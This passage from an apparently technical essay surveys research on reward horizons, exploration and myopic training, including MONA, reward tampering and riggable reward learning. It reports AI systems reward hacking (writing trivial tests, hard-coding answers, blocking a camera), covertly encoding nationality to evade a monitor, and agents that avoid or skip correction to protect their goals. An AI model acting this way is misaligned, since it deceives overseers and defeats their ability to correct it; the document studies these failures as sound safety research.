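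The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's moves in held-out situations, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. The maze was also fully visible, so the experiment didn't test exploration, but it does support the idea that a model can hold the relevant information and not use it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports the same kind of gap in games against other players, and a separate failure to form accurate beliefs from what the model observes.

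An experimenter needs some measure of a model's beliefs that doesn't come from its choices. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) estimates a model's beliefs from the experiments it selects, because models don't always state their beliefs fully. These estimates are useful to compare with what the model says, but an experimenter who relied on them alone would mistake every failure to act on a belief for a different belief.

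### Training across several attempts

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and the designer decides which rewards count towards each action. If only rewards from the current attempt at a task, or *episode*, count, the end of the episode acts as a reward cutoff, and training gives the model no reason to learn something that would help only in the next episode.

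Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, moved this cutoff. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same problem and has it write a reflection after each failure. An action in the first attempt receives credit for

$$G = g_0 + \gamma g_1 + \gamma^2 g_2,$$

where $g_0$ is the reward still to come in that attempt, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the rewards from the second and third, and $\gamma$ is the weight on later attempts, normally 0.6. In Minesweeper, for example, a player with one attempt should avoid mines above all. A player with three can afford a riskier click if the result will help on the next try.

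They trained Qwen3-4B this way and compared it with the same model trained on separate attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, alongside the result for the best single-attempt method.

| Task | Training | First attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Single attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Online shopping | Single attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
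| Online shopping | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban | Single attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

In Minesweeper and shopping, LaMer does worse than the single-attempt model on the first attempt and much better on later ones, as one would expect of an agent that gives up some immediate reward to learn. Suppose each success in Minesweeper is worth 1. At $\gamma = 0.6$, LaMer's results are worth 0.60 per problem and the single-attempt model's are worth 0.54. At $\gamma = 0$, they are worth 0.44 and 0.52. LaMer's results are worth more when $\gamma$ is above about 0.36.

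Some of the improvement may not come from exploration. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the whole board is visible, so the model has no hidden facts to discover and must be learning something else from its failures, such as which plans don't work. LaMer also gives the model practice in using its earlier attempts, which single-attempt training doesn't. What the model kept from those attempts affected its results even when the rewards stayed the same. In Minesweeper, it solved 80.5% of problems within three attempts when it kept only its reflections, and 69.5% when it kept only the record of its moves.

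Changing only the discount factor $\gamma$ and keeping the rest of the method fixed is a cleaner test of the horizon's effect. Jiang and colleagues found that a $\gamma$ of 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and shopping, and 0.9 for Minesweeper. Giving the future more weight therefore helped up to a point that depended on the task.

Counting later rewards in training doesn't guarantee exploration, though. Schmied and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma 2 models on bandits and credited each choice with the rewards that followed it in the game. The share of arms that the smallest model tried fell at first, then rose to about 12 points above where it started, but it remained well short of full coverage. Adding a bonus of 1 for choosing an untried arm raised coverage from 50% to 70%. Training the model to imitate UCB brought its regret close to UCB's, so even a small model could carry out a good exploration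 strategy. When trained on rewards alone, it may have explored too rarely for them to reinforce exploration.

Bandit training can make a model greedier. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), trained models had lower regret over games of 300 rounds, but they permanently abandoned the best arm more often than the untrained model. In a given game, they chose it either nearly always or hardly ever. Average regret can hide this failure, because low regret in the games where the model settles on the best arm offsets high regret in the others.

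A model can also learn to explore for one horizon and fail to adjust to another. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) reports this problem in search agents trained with a fixed budget or none, and finds that agents trained across many budgets adapt even to unseen ones. LaMer's agents always trained with up to three attempts. If they were told they had only one, agents that plan ahead should make a more cautious first attempt at Minesweeper, while agents that had merely learned to explore first would take the same risks.

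## Does a short reward horizon make an AI system safer, and what does it cost in learning?

LaMer lengthened the reward horizon in training so that a model would explore. Some safety researchers recommend shortening it instead, because an agent that counts only near-term rewards has less to gain from long-term schemes against its designers. How much protection this gives depends on whether the agent's planning, its objective or its training is short-sighted.

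### Three things called myopia

AI researchers call a planner myopic if it looks only a few steps ahead, an objective myopic if it contains only near-term reward, and training myopic if it rewards only near-term results. A chess program can be myopic in one of these senses but not in another.

Suppose a chess program searches three moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a formula that its designers fitted to the results of complete games. It will still sacrifice its queen for a win twenty moves later if the formula gives the resulting position a high score.

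Another program can search to the end of the game, but its objective is the value of the pieces it captures in the next three moves. It will take a free pawn even if its search shows that this leads to checkmate on the fourth move.

A grandmaster trains a third program by marking each move as soon as the program plays it. The result of the game never affects the training. Still, the program may learn to search twenty moves ahead, because this helps it find moves the grandmaster will like. It may even end up trying to win rather than to get good marks, since both aims led to much the same moves in training.

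The reward-myopic agent of Evans and colleagues neither plans nor counts rewards beyond $C_g$, so its lookahead and its objective are both short. Designers have less control over a trained system, because they can choose which results to reward but don't write the planner or the objective that training produces.

### Why a cutoff could remove the incentive to gain power

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step by doing its task. It could instead spend three steps earning nothing while it takes control of the system that records its reward, and then collect 2 per step. If it counts only the reward from the next $k$ steps, taking control is worth $2(k-3)$ and doing the task is worth $k$. Taking control is worth more only when $k$ is above 6, so an agent with $C_g = 6$ has no reason to start, however long it will actually run.

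Taking control and trying the unknown arm in the chocolate problem both give up some immediate reward for a later gain. A short reward horizon therefore discourages an agent from seeking knowledge as well as power.

A cutoff just below the threshold gives little protection against accidents. If an agent with $C_g = 5$ completes the first of the three steps by a random slip, finishing the other two is worth $2 \times 3 = 6$, compared with 5 for going back to its task, so it finishes taking control. An agent with $C_g = 1$ would go back to its task even with one step left.

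### MONA: short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes two or more steps to get a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. Each step is necessary, but none is enough alone.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training adjusts each action $a$ in state $s$ to maximize only

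$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later. Filan (2025), a co-author of the book on bounded agents, describes this as optimizing actions against a human's sense of whether they are generally good. It is a form of reward shaping, like the bonus that guided a greedy agent along the number line, but an overseer's forecast replaces the distance to the goal.

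Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all its later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its present state, reward and approval. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, but not by preparing to mislead the overseer later.

The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that bad code could pass. It got more reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough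 tests.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, even though a monitor found almost no mentions of it. It had learned to describe the same finances more or less favorably depending on nationality. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed the same.

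The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both for a reward of 2. A MONA agent with a perfect overseer pushed in one box and stopped, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. MONA training also removed this behavior from an agent that had already learned it.

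When the overseer was less accurate, the agent sometimes couldn't complete the task with the shortest horizon. A somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without the cheating, but a still longer one brought the cheating back. The best horizon therefore depends on how well the overseer can predict what will help.

### What the overseer may look at

The overseer must judge an action without seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues tested an alternative in the loan environment. They had a fixed copy of the decision-making model decide each case from the rewritten application, and used the outcome as the approval for the rewriting step. The agent soon learned to convey nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary. It was still short-sighted at each step, but the approval now included the later reward that the cutoff was supposed to exclude.

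They describe safer and riskier ways to construct approval. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. This is very restrictive because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan. A more flexible method is to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task. The overseer could also delegate the forecast to a research team or a prediction market, but these forecasters might recognize a trick that will earn a high reward without reporting that it is a trick.

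Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer with trained classifiers. One predicted the probability of the intended behavior and another the probability of cheating, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. The table compares the best result with figures from the original release.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended | Neither |
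|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA, learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that did nothing would also have a cheating rate of zero. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes its failures to insufficient training. The classifiers also needed examples of cheating to learn from, whereas much of MONA's appeal is that it should work even when the overseer can't recognize the cheating.

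*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes myopic training with approval (MONA) as a rare example of limited optimization that researchers have tested in frontier systems. However, those tests used a small model on two-step tasks. They also didn't cover cheating within a single step, which MONA can't prevent. In the programming environment, for instance, a model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents often hard-code solutions to automated tests this way.

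### An outer loop can restore the incentive

Short-sighted training can fail if another process selects among the agents it produces. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their results by changing their future inputs. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks can improve its results by getting better at predicting or by making its users more predictable.

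In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more immediate reward than cooperating, so a short-sighted agent should always defect. It then averages −0.5, while an agent that always cooperates averages 0. An agent passes the test by defecting, because cooperating here means giving up immediate reward to influence the future.

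Simple learners that adjusted their behavior only for immediate reward passed almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated. Some had cooperated by chance and earned higher rewards later, so the training process copied them, even though no learner had to plan ahead. Large populations and frequent copying made this more likely.

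A company could create a similar loop without a special algorithm. If it trained several recommenders on immediate clicks and kept the one with the most engagement after a month, it would be selecting for effects that the training ignored.

Even without an outer loop, a learner meant to be short-sighted can fail to act that way. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with no weight on future rewards, and in three of five runs the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. This happened because of how the agent estimated the value of each move. An agent that tends to repeat its moves mostly sees the reward for cooperating after cooperating, which is 0, and for defecting after defecting, which is −0.5. Cooperation can then look better, even though defecting would give more reward after either move.

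The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so the benefits of each learner's cooperation go to the next one. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of simple learners in most settings. With ten learners and copying after every step, cooperation could still reach 20%.

The remedy worked poorly in a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing people articles on a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the recommendations came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The simulation guaranteed some change, so the result shows the outer loop's effect but not how much real news services change their users.

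### Exploring without a long reward horizon

If a short horizon gives an agent too little reason to explore, its designer can use something other than reward to decide when it explores. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI that works this way. BoMAI exchanges text with a human operator in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward from the current episode. The operator gives all of that reward before opening the door to leave, which ends the episode, so influence over the outside world can't increase it.

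In most episodes, BoMAI plans with the single model of the world that it considers most probable, as if that model were certainly correct. This makes it even less inclined to explore than a greedy agent. In the most probable model of the chocolate problem, the unknown arm never gives champagne, so BoMAI would choose chocolate however little it was worth.

It learns through occasional exploratory episodes, in which a human mentor chooses all the actions. The probability that episode $i$ is exploratory is

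$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \eta\, IG_i\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant and $IG_i$ is how much BoMAI expects such an episode to change its beliefs about the world and about how the mentor behaves. The information doesn't have to lead to more reward before some cutoff. If the mentor tries the unknown arm and finds champagne, BoMAI can choose it in every later episode.

The mentor takes over less and less often. The expected information from an episode is at least $p_i \times IG_i$, which is at least $p_i^2/\eta$. If BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty $H$, it can't gain more than $H$ in total, so

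$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i^2\right] \le \eta H.$$

A constant exploration probability of 1% would eventually exceed this limit. A probability of $1/i$ in episode $i$ could stay within it, and the mentor would then act in about 7 of the first thousand episodes and 14 of the first million.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, provided the true environment and the mentor's true behavior are among the possibilities it considers. They expect BoMAI to do much better than the mentor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. For example, if the mentor never tries the unknown arm, BoMAI may never learn about the champagne.

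The safety result also holds only in the limit. Early on, BoMAI might believe a false model in which events outside the room increase its reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a 2021 version of the work, gives only informal arguments that experience would soon correct such beliefs. The design also needs far too much computation to run, since BoMAI has to simulate many possible worlds. Even in a sealed room, it could try to persuade the operator to give it a higher reward than it deserves.

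### How much must a short-sighted agent know?

A short horizon can also reduce how much an agent needs to know about its world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that receive a goal and act to achieve it. A goal's depth $n$ is the number of subgoals that the agent must complete in order. Suppose that on every goal up to this depth, an agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who sees only how the agent acts on various goals can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition between states with an error of at most

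$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a true probability of 0.5 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.07 for depth 101. The bound is uninformative at depth 1.

Longer goals reveal more. For example, if a button turns on a lamp 90% of the time, an experimenter can give an agent 100 presses and a choice between two goals: the lamp lights more than $k$ times, or it lights at most $k$ times. The best choice is the first goal when $k$ is 89 and the second when $k$ is 90. The value of $k$ at which the agent switches therefore gives a good estimate of the probability that a press lights the lamp.

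Now suppose the agent has one press and wants the lamp on immediately. It can choose this button or another that works 60% of the time. It chooses the first, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 20% and 10%. Its choice shows which button is more likely to work, but either probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on the next step, its policy need not narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability.

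Such an agent therefore doesn't need a model of the world, but it could still have one. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of the world, so it doesn't directly cover bandits with hidden payoffs. It shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition probabilities fairly accurately even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

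The result applies to an agent's behavior, however it was trained. If MONA produced an agent that reliably completed long tasks of this kind, its policy would also have to contain an accurate model of the world, even though training rewarded only one step at a time. Myopic training therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay ignorant of long-term consequences. It does require the overseer to supply knowledge that an ordinary agent could learn from the results of its actions.

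### The dispute over myopic training

Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training* questions whether myopic training is useful. Farquhar and colleagues cite its warning that a model may itself learn to optimize for something even if training doesn't reward long-term plans, and they accept that MONA can't rule this out. A model might also carry out a long-term scheme because of a "character" it acquired in other training. MONA only stops reinforcement learning from rewarding such schemes, so myopic training isn't enough to make a system safe, though it may still remove one source of danger.

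A more practical objection is that MONA requires the overseer to know too much. Suppose an assistant drafts a grant application. Ordinary training can reinforce the assistant's choices after the application succeeds. With MONA, someone must judge each choice in advance. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol initially looked like a blunder to experts, so a human overseer would probably have discouraged it.

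Supporters reply that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, and that AI assistants could help the overseer judge. An agent could then surpass any unaided human without surpassing its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues still expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also acknowledges a loss of performance. Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on how far we can trust the final reward. In Go, the final reward reliably reflects who won, so there is little reason to give up moves like Move 37. The final reward for a grant application is less reliable, because a persuasive but dishonest application might win funding.

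Critics also argue that approval has the same weakness as reward. If the overseer approves actions because they should lead to good results, an agent can gain approval for any plan whose results the overseer would wrongly consider good. Supporters reply that the overseer must at least foresee how the plan would work, so an agent that discovers a trick the overseer hasn't thought of gets no extra approval for preparing it. The loan experiment partly supports both sides, since MONA prevented the trick when approval came from foresight but not when it came from outcomes. Critics therefore have a strong case wherever overseers need to see outcomes to give useful feedback.

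Self-fulfilling predictions raise a different problem, because an agent can earn reward by influencing the world even if it ignores future rewards. Krueger and colleagues give the example of raising an asset's value by publicly predicting that it will rise. Or suppose a system must announce whether a bank will suffer a run, and its only reward is for being right this time. If it predicts a run, frightened customers make the prediction come true 95% of the time. If it predicts no run, it is right 80% of the time. The system therefore maximizes its immediate reward by predicting a run.

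One remedy is to keep a random sample of predictions secret and reward the system only for those. A secret prediction can't frighten anyone, so the system gains nothing from causing a run. But if the designer keeps one prediction in a hundred secret, the system gets feedback on only 1% of them, and it never learns how people respond to the predictions they hear.

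## Does ignoring future updates change an AI system's incentive to ask or to steer what it is taught?

A system that influences people through its predictions may also influence the people who teach it. It can choose whether to ask them something, whom to ask and when. These choices all depend on what it expects to learn.

### What a question is worth

Suppose an assistant must do one of two tasks and doesn't know which one its user wants. Both are equally likely. The assistant gets a reward of 1 for doing the right task and −1 for doing the wrong one. It can ask the user, who will answer truthfully, but asking reduces the reward by 0.1.

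Guessing gives the assistant an expected reward of 0. An assistant that expects to learn from the answer values asking at $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. One that expects to learn nothing thinks it would still have to guess after asking, so it values asking at −0.1. It therefore guesses immediately and does the wrong task half the time.

If the assistant can ask now, $C_m = 1$ is enough for it to take the answer into account. If the user is in another building two steps away, it needs $C_m = 3$ to do so, because each step uses up one of the observations the assistant expects to learn from, as in Restaurant Search. With $C_m = 2$, it guesses without leaving if walking reduces its reward at all.

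The two steps matter less if they are part of the task. When both tasks begin with the same preparation, an assistant with $C_m = 1$ does the preparation, plans again, and asks the question because it is now within the cutoff.

A reward-myopic assistant needs a planning horizon of $C_g = 2$ steps to ask immediately, because the question takes one step and the task takes another. With $C_g = 1$, it counts the downside of asking but not the benefit. If it has to walk to the user first, it needs $C_g = 4$.

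The two kinds of short-sightedness also affect how much reward the assistant will give up for an answer. Suppose the answer applies to ten jobs, the assistant learns nothing from the results of the jobs, and asking reduces its reward by 1.5. An assistant with $C_m = 1$ counts all ten jobs and values asking at 8.5. One with $C_g = 2$ counts only the first job and values asking at −0.5, so it guesses every time.

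An assistant can also be confident enough about the task not to ask. If it gives the likelier task a probability of $p$, guessing has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, so for a single job it should ask only if the penalty for asking is less than $2(1-p)$. With a penalty of 0.1, it stops asking once it is more than 95% sure.

### Planning around an answer that comes later

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares two ways to build a helpful system, which Rohin Shah also explained on the podcast TalkRL. In *reward learning*, one module infers what the user wants, possibly as a probability distribution over goals, and a second module acts on that conclusion. In *assistance*, a single planner does both jobs. It assumes that the user knows the true goal, and it treats learning about that goal as one more way to achieve it.

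Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her. The crust is the same for all three, so an assistive robot can make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her about the filling and then finish the pie. Reward learning can't produce this plan, because the planning module has no way to ask a question.

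By these definitions, the second module has an update cutoff of zero for the user's goals. It may account for its uncertainty, but it doesn't plan for that uncertainty to shrink. A robot with $C_m = 1$ would do a little better. It would make the crust because every pie needs one, and if Alice were home by then, it would ask her. But if she were one step late, it would have no reason to wait and would pick a filling at random.

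The two designs are equivalent if all communication happens before any action. Shah also distinguishes how a system behaves from how its designers train it. Training on human feedback could produce either kind of behavior, so knowing that a model was trained this way isn't enough to predict whether it will plan to ask for more feedback.

Expecting an answer can also change what an assistant does while it waits. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies assistants that will learn their true goal at a known time and can't learn anything about it before then. The best policy balances expected reward against the ability to pursue a range of possible goals. For example, suppose the user will name the right task in the third observation from now. Until then, the assistant can sell the tools for one task for a reward of 0.2, but it can then do only the other task. With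 $C_m = 3$, it keeps both sets of tools and expects a reward of 1. With $C_m = 2$, it expects to have to guess the task whether or not it sells, so it sells one set for the 0.2.

Most earlier experiments on assistance used small grids and around ten possible goals or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant for players building in Minecraft, with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. This assistant doesn't have to ask, because it can learn from what the player builds and corrects. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* deals with advising people whose goals and biases are both unknown. Its assistant plans with the beliefs it expects to hold later, so it can account for what it will learn about the user.

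A user's goals may also change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant sees the actions and the reward in each round, but never the preference behind them, so it can't tell what another action would have earned. The paper proves fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance in what it calls the adaptive setting. Even a simple change makes answers less valuable. Suppose the user's preference has a 20% chance of being redrawn before each of the ten jobs except the first. One answer is then worth 4.46 over all ten jobs instead of 10.

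### When the answer depends on whom you ask

An agent that can ask questions may also be able to choose the answer it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Succeeding as a banker gives a reward of 10 and succeeding as a doctor gives 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so it asks the mother. It would do so even with a penalty of 1 for asking her, since it would still get 9 instead of 1. But asking her is then worse for both a future banker and a future doctor, because either would do better without the penalty.

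Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the average goal it produces depends on how the agent behaves. Ordinary Bayesian learning about a fixed fact isn't riggable. As with the slot machines, the agent's future estimates must average out to its present estimate, so it can't plan to push its belief in a chosen direction. A process is *uninfluenceable*, which is stricter than not being riggable, if facts outside the agent's control determine the goal and the agent only discovers them.

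A small grid experiment tested the difference. Money lies one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west, and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its goal is an even mixture of the two careers. The mother's answer counts as correct, so a *counterfactual* agent pursues the goal she would have named if it had gone straight to her, whatever it actually does.

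The table gives each agent's reward according to the correct goal. The middle column follows from the paper's rules for an agent that plans as if no answer will ever change its goal, rather than from the paper's experiments.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Agent that expects no updates | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
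| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | 2.45 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because "banker" becomes its goal only when it hears that answer. In the third row, it can't predict either parent's answer. It asks the father because he is closer, and he gives the wrong answer half the time.

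The agent that expects no updates always goes straight to the money. This works well here only because the money is worth much more than the stethoscope. If both careers were worth 10, it would still get 4.9 in the last row, while an agent that asked would get 9.7.

In the second row, these two agents behave identically for different reasons. The ordinary agent knows that asking even the nearer parent would turn it into a doctor with a reward of 0.7, so it doesn't ask and keeps its mixed goal, under which the money is worth 4.9. The agent that expects no updates sees no use in asking. They would behave differently if the mother were about to telephone. Her call would save the ordinary agent the walk but still leave it with a reward of only 0.9, so it would give up as much as 4 to block the call, while the other agent would give up nothing.

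### Planning with the present goal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines agents that judge their plans by their current goal. In one example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favors rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that directly change its rewards for rocks and diamonds.

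| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Changes its reward function to value both, then collects both |
| Uses its present reward function and allows for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| Tries to learn what the user intends | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

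The second agent protects its goal because it knows that a future self with a different goal would stop collecting rocks. The third plans as if it will control all its later actions and never see a new reward function. But it does adopt the new one, so it makes the same kind of mistake as an update-myopic agent, whose future self learns more than the agent expected. The third agent's cutoff is zero only for changes to its goal, so it can still plan to learn where the diamonds are.

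The example of the assistant with two tasks shows that the incentives to ask and to steer are closely related. Suppose the assistant now has a definite goal, which values task A at 1 and task B at −1. Before it starts work, the user will hold a feedback session and change its goal to favor B. The assistant can skip the session for a penalty of 0.1, and it evaluates every outcome by its current goal.

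| | Unsure of the task: ask | Unsure of the task: guess | Due for correction: skip the session | Due for correction: attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects updates | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Ignores updates | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The assistant that expects updates asks when it is unsure and avoids correction when it is sure, while the one that ignores updates does neither. This follows from the definitions alone, so it describes what such agents have reason to do, not what any trained system has done.

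Among update cutoffs, only $C_m = 0$ removes the assistant's incentive to steer. With $C_m = 1$, it ignores a session that is three steps away, but it replans at each step and will skip the session when it comes next, if it still can. A reward cutoff of $C_g = 1$ would also remove the incentive, because the assistant would count the penalty for skipping the session but not the task that follows. But $C_g = 2$ is the shortest reward cutoff at which it would ask a question, and at that cutoff it would also skip the session.

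A designer who wants an assistant to ask but not to resist correction therefore has to choose which updates the assistant expects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the last two agents in their example. The combined agent plans to learn what the user intends, but it ignores any future change to the learning process itself. If the process causes problems, the user can replace it, and the agent has no reason to interfere.

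Ignoring future changes to the reward function also has drawbacks. An agent that collects rocks today without preparing for a new goal may have to remove them tomorrow to make room for diamonds. It has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage, or to seek out a user who isn't already on its path. The result also depends on two assumptions. The reward function must score only the state of the world, and it must affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people could read the reward function, for example, an agent might change it to persuade them that the agent would cooperate.

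An agent whose goal is to learn the user's intentions has no incentive to bias the answers, but it does have an incentive to get more of them, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user by force. The formula for a single question suggests when this could happen. If the tasks are worth 1,000 and −1,000 instead of 1 and −1, an assistant with even odds will accept any penalty up to 1,000 for an answer. If its designers haven't included the user's distress in that penalty, the assistant won't take the distress into account.

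Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA may take later changes to their goals into account, while methods such as Q-learning may ignore them. This fits the difference between their learning targets, since SARSA uses the estimated value of the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among the available actions.

### Taking advice without counting on more

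The teacher may have its own interests too. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, study an adviser with information the agent lacks, such as a navigation app with traffic data. The adviser announces in advance how its advice will depend on that information, and the agent uses the advice only if doing so serves the agent's own interests.

They define an *advice-myopic* agent as one that uses the present advice and counts all future rewards, but assumes that the adviser will disappear after this step. Its value for an action is

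$$R^+(s,\theta,a) = R(s,\theta,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V_0(s')\right],$$

where $\theta$ is the fact that only the adviser knows, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V_0(s')$ is the most the agent could expect from the next state onwards without any advice. The hidden fact changes at random at every step, so today's advice says nothing about tomorrow's traffic. The last term therefore doesn't depend on the adviser's strategy, and the agent can calculate it in advance. It acts exactly like an agent that counts only the immediate reward, plus a fixed bonus for each action.

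This makes the adviser's problem much easier. Because the bonus is fixed, the adviser can work out separately for each state which actions its advice could bring about, and can find the best strategy in polynomial time. With a far-sighted agent, advice promised in one state can change what the agent does in others. Gan and colleagues prove that in this case, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably come close to the adviser's best result.

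In the example, the adviser wants to lead the agent through a second location to a third. Two roads lead to the second location, and on each visit only the adviser knows which one is good. A reward's value halves with each step of delay.

| Agent | Adviser's strategy | Adviser's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-myopic | Always name the good road | 6 |
| Far-sighted | Always name the good road | 1.33 |
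| Far-sighted | Name the good road only 55% of the time | 5.55 |
| Far-sighted | Always name the good road, but stop advising if the agent disobeys | 6 |

The honest strategy fails with the far-sighted agent because the advice is so useful that the agent keeps returning to the start for more instead of going on to the third location. The adviser can prevent this by giving worse advice or threatening to withhold it. The advice-myopic agent doesn't expect more advice, so it goes on to the third location without either measure.

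Gan and colleagues prove that the threat always works in their model. A far-sighted agent does at least as well by following the advice as by losing it, so the adviser can always get the payoff it would get from an advice-myopic agent. In their simulations, the adviser did much better with good advice strategies than by staying silent. On random problems, the results for agents that counted only immediate rewards were very similar to those for advice-myopic agents, but this is weak evidence about the effect of foresight, because every action in those problems led to equally good prospects on average.

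Foresight thus makes the agent harder to plan for, but it also lets the adviser influence the agent by threatening to withhold information. For example, a navigation company could keep drivers on routes they would otherwise leave by threatening to cut off the traffic reports they depend on.
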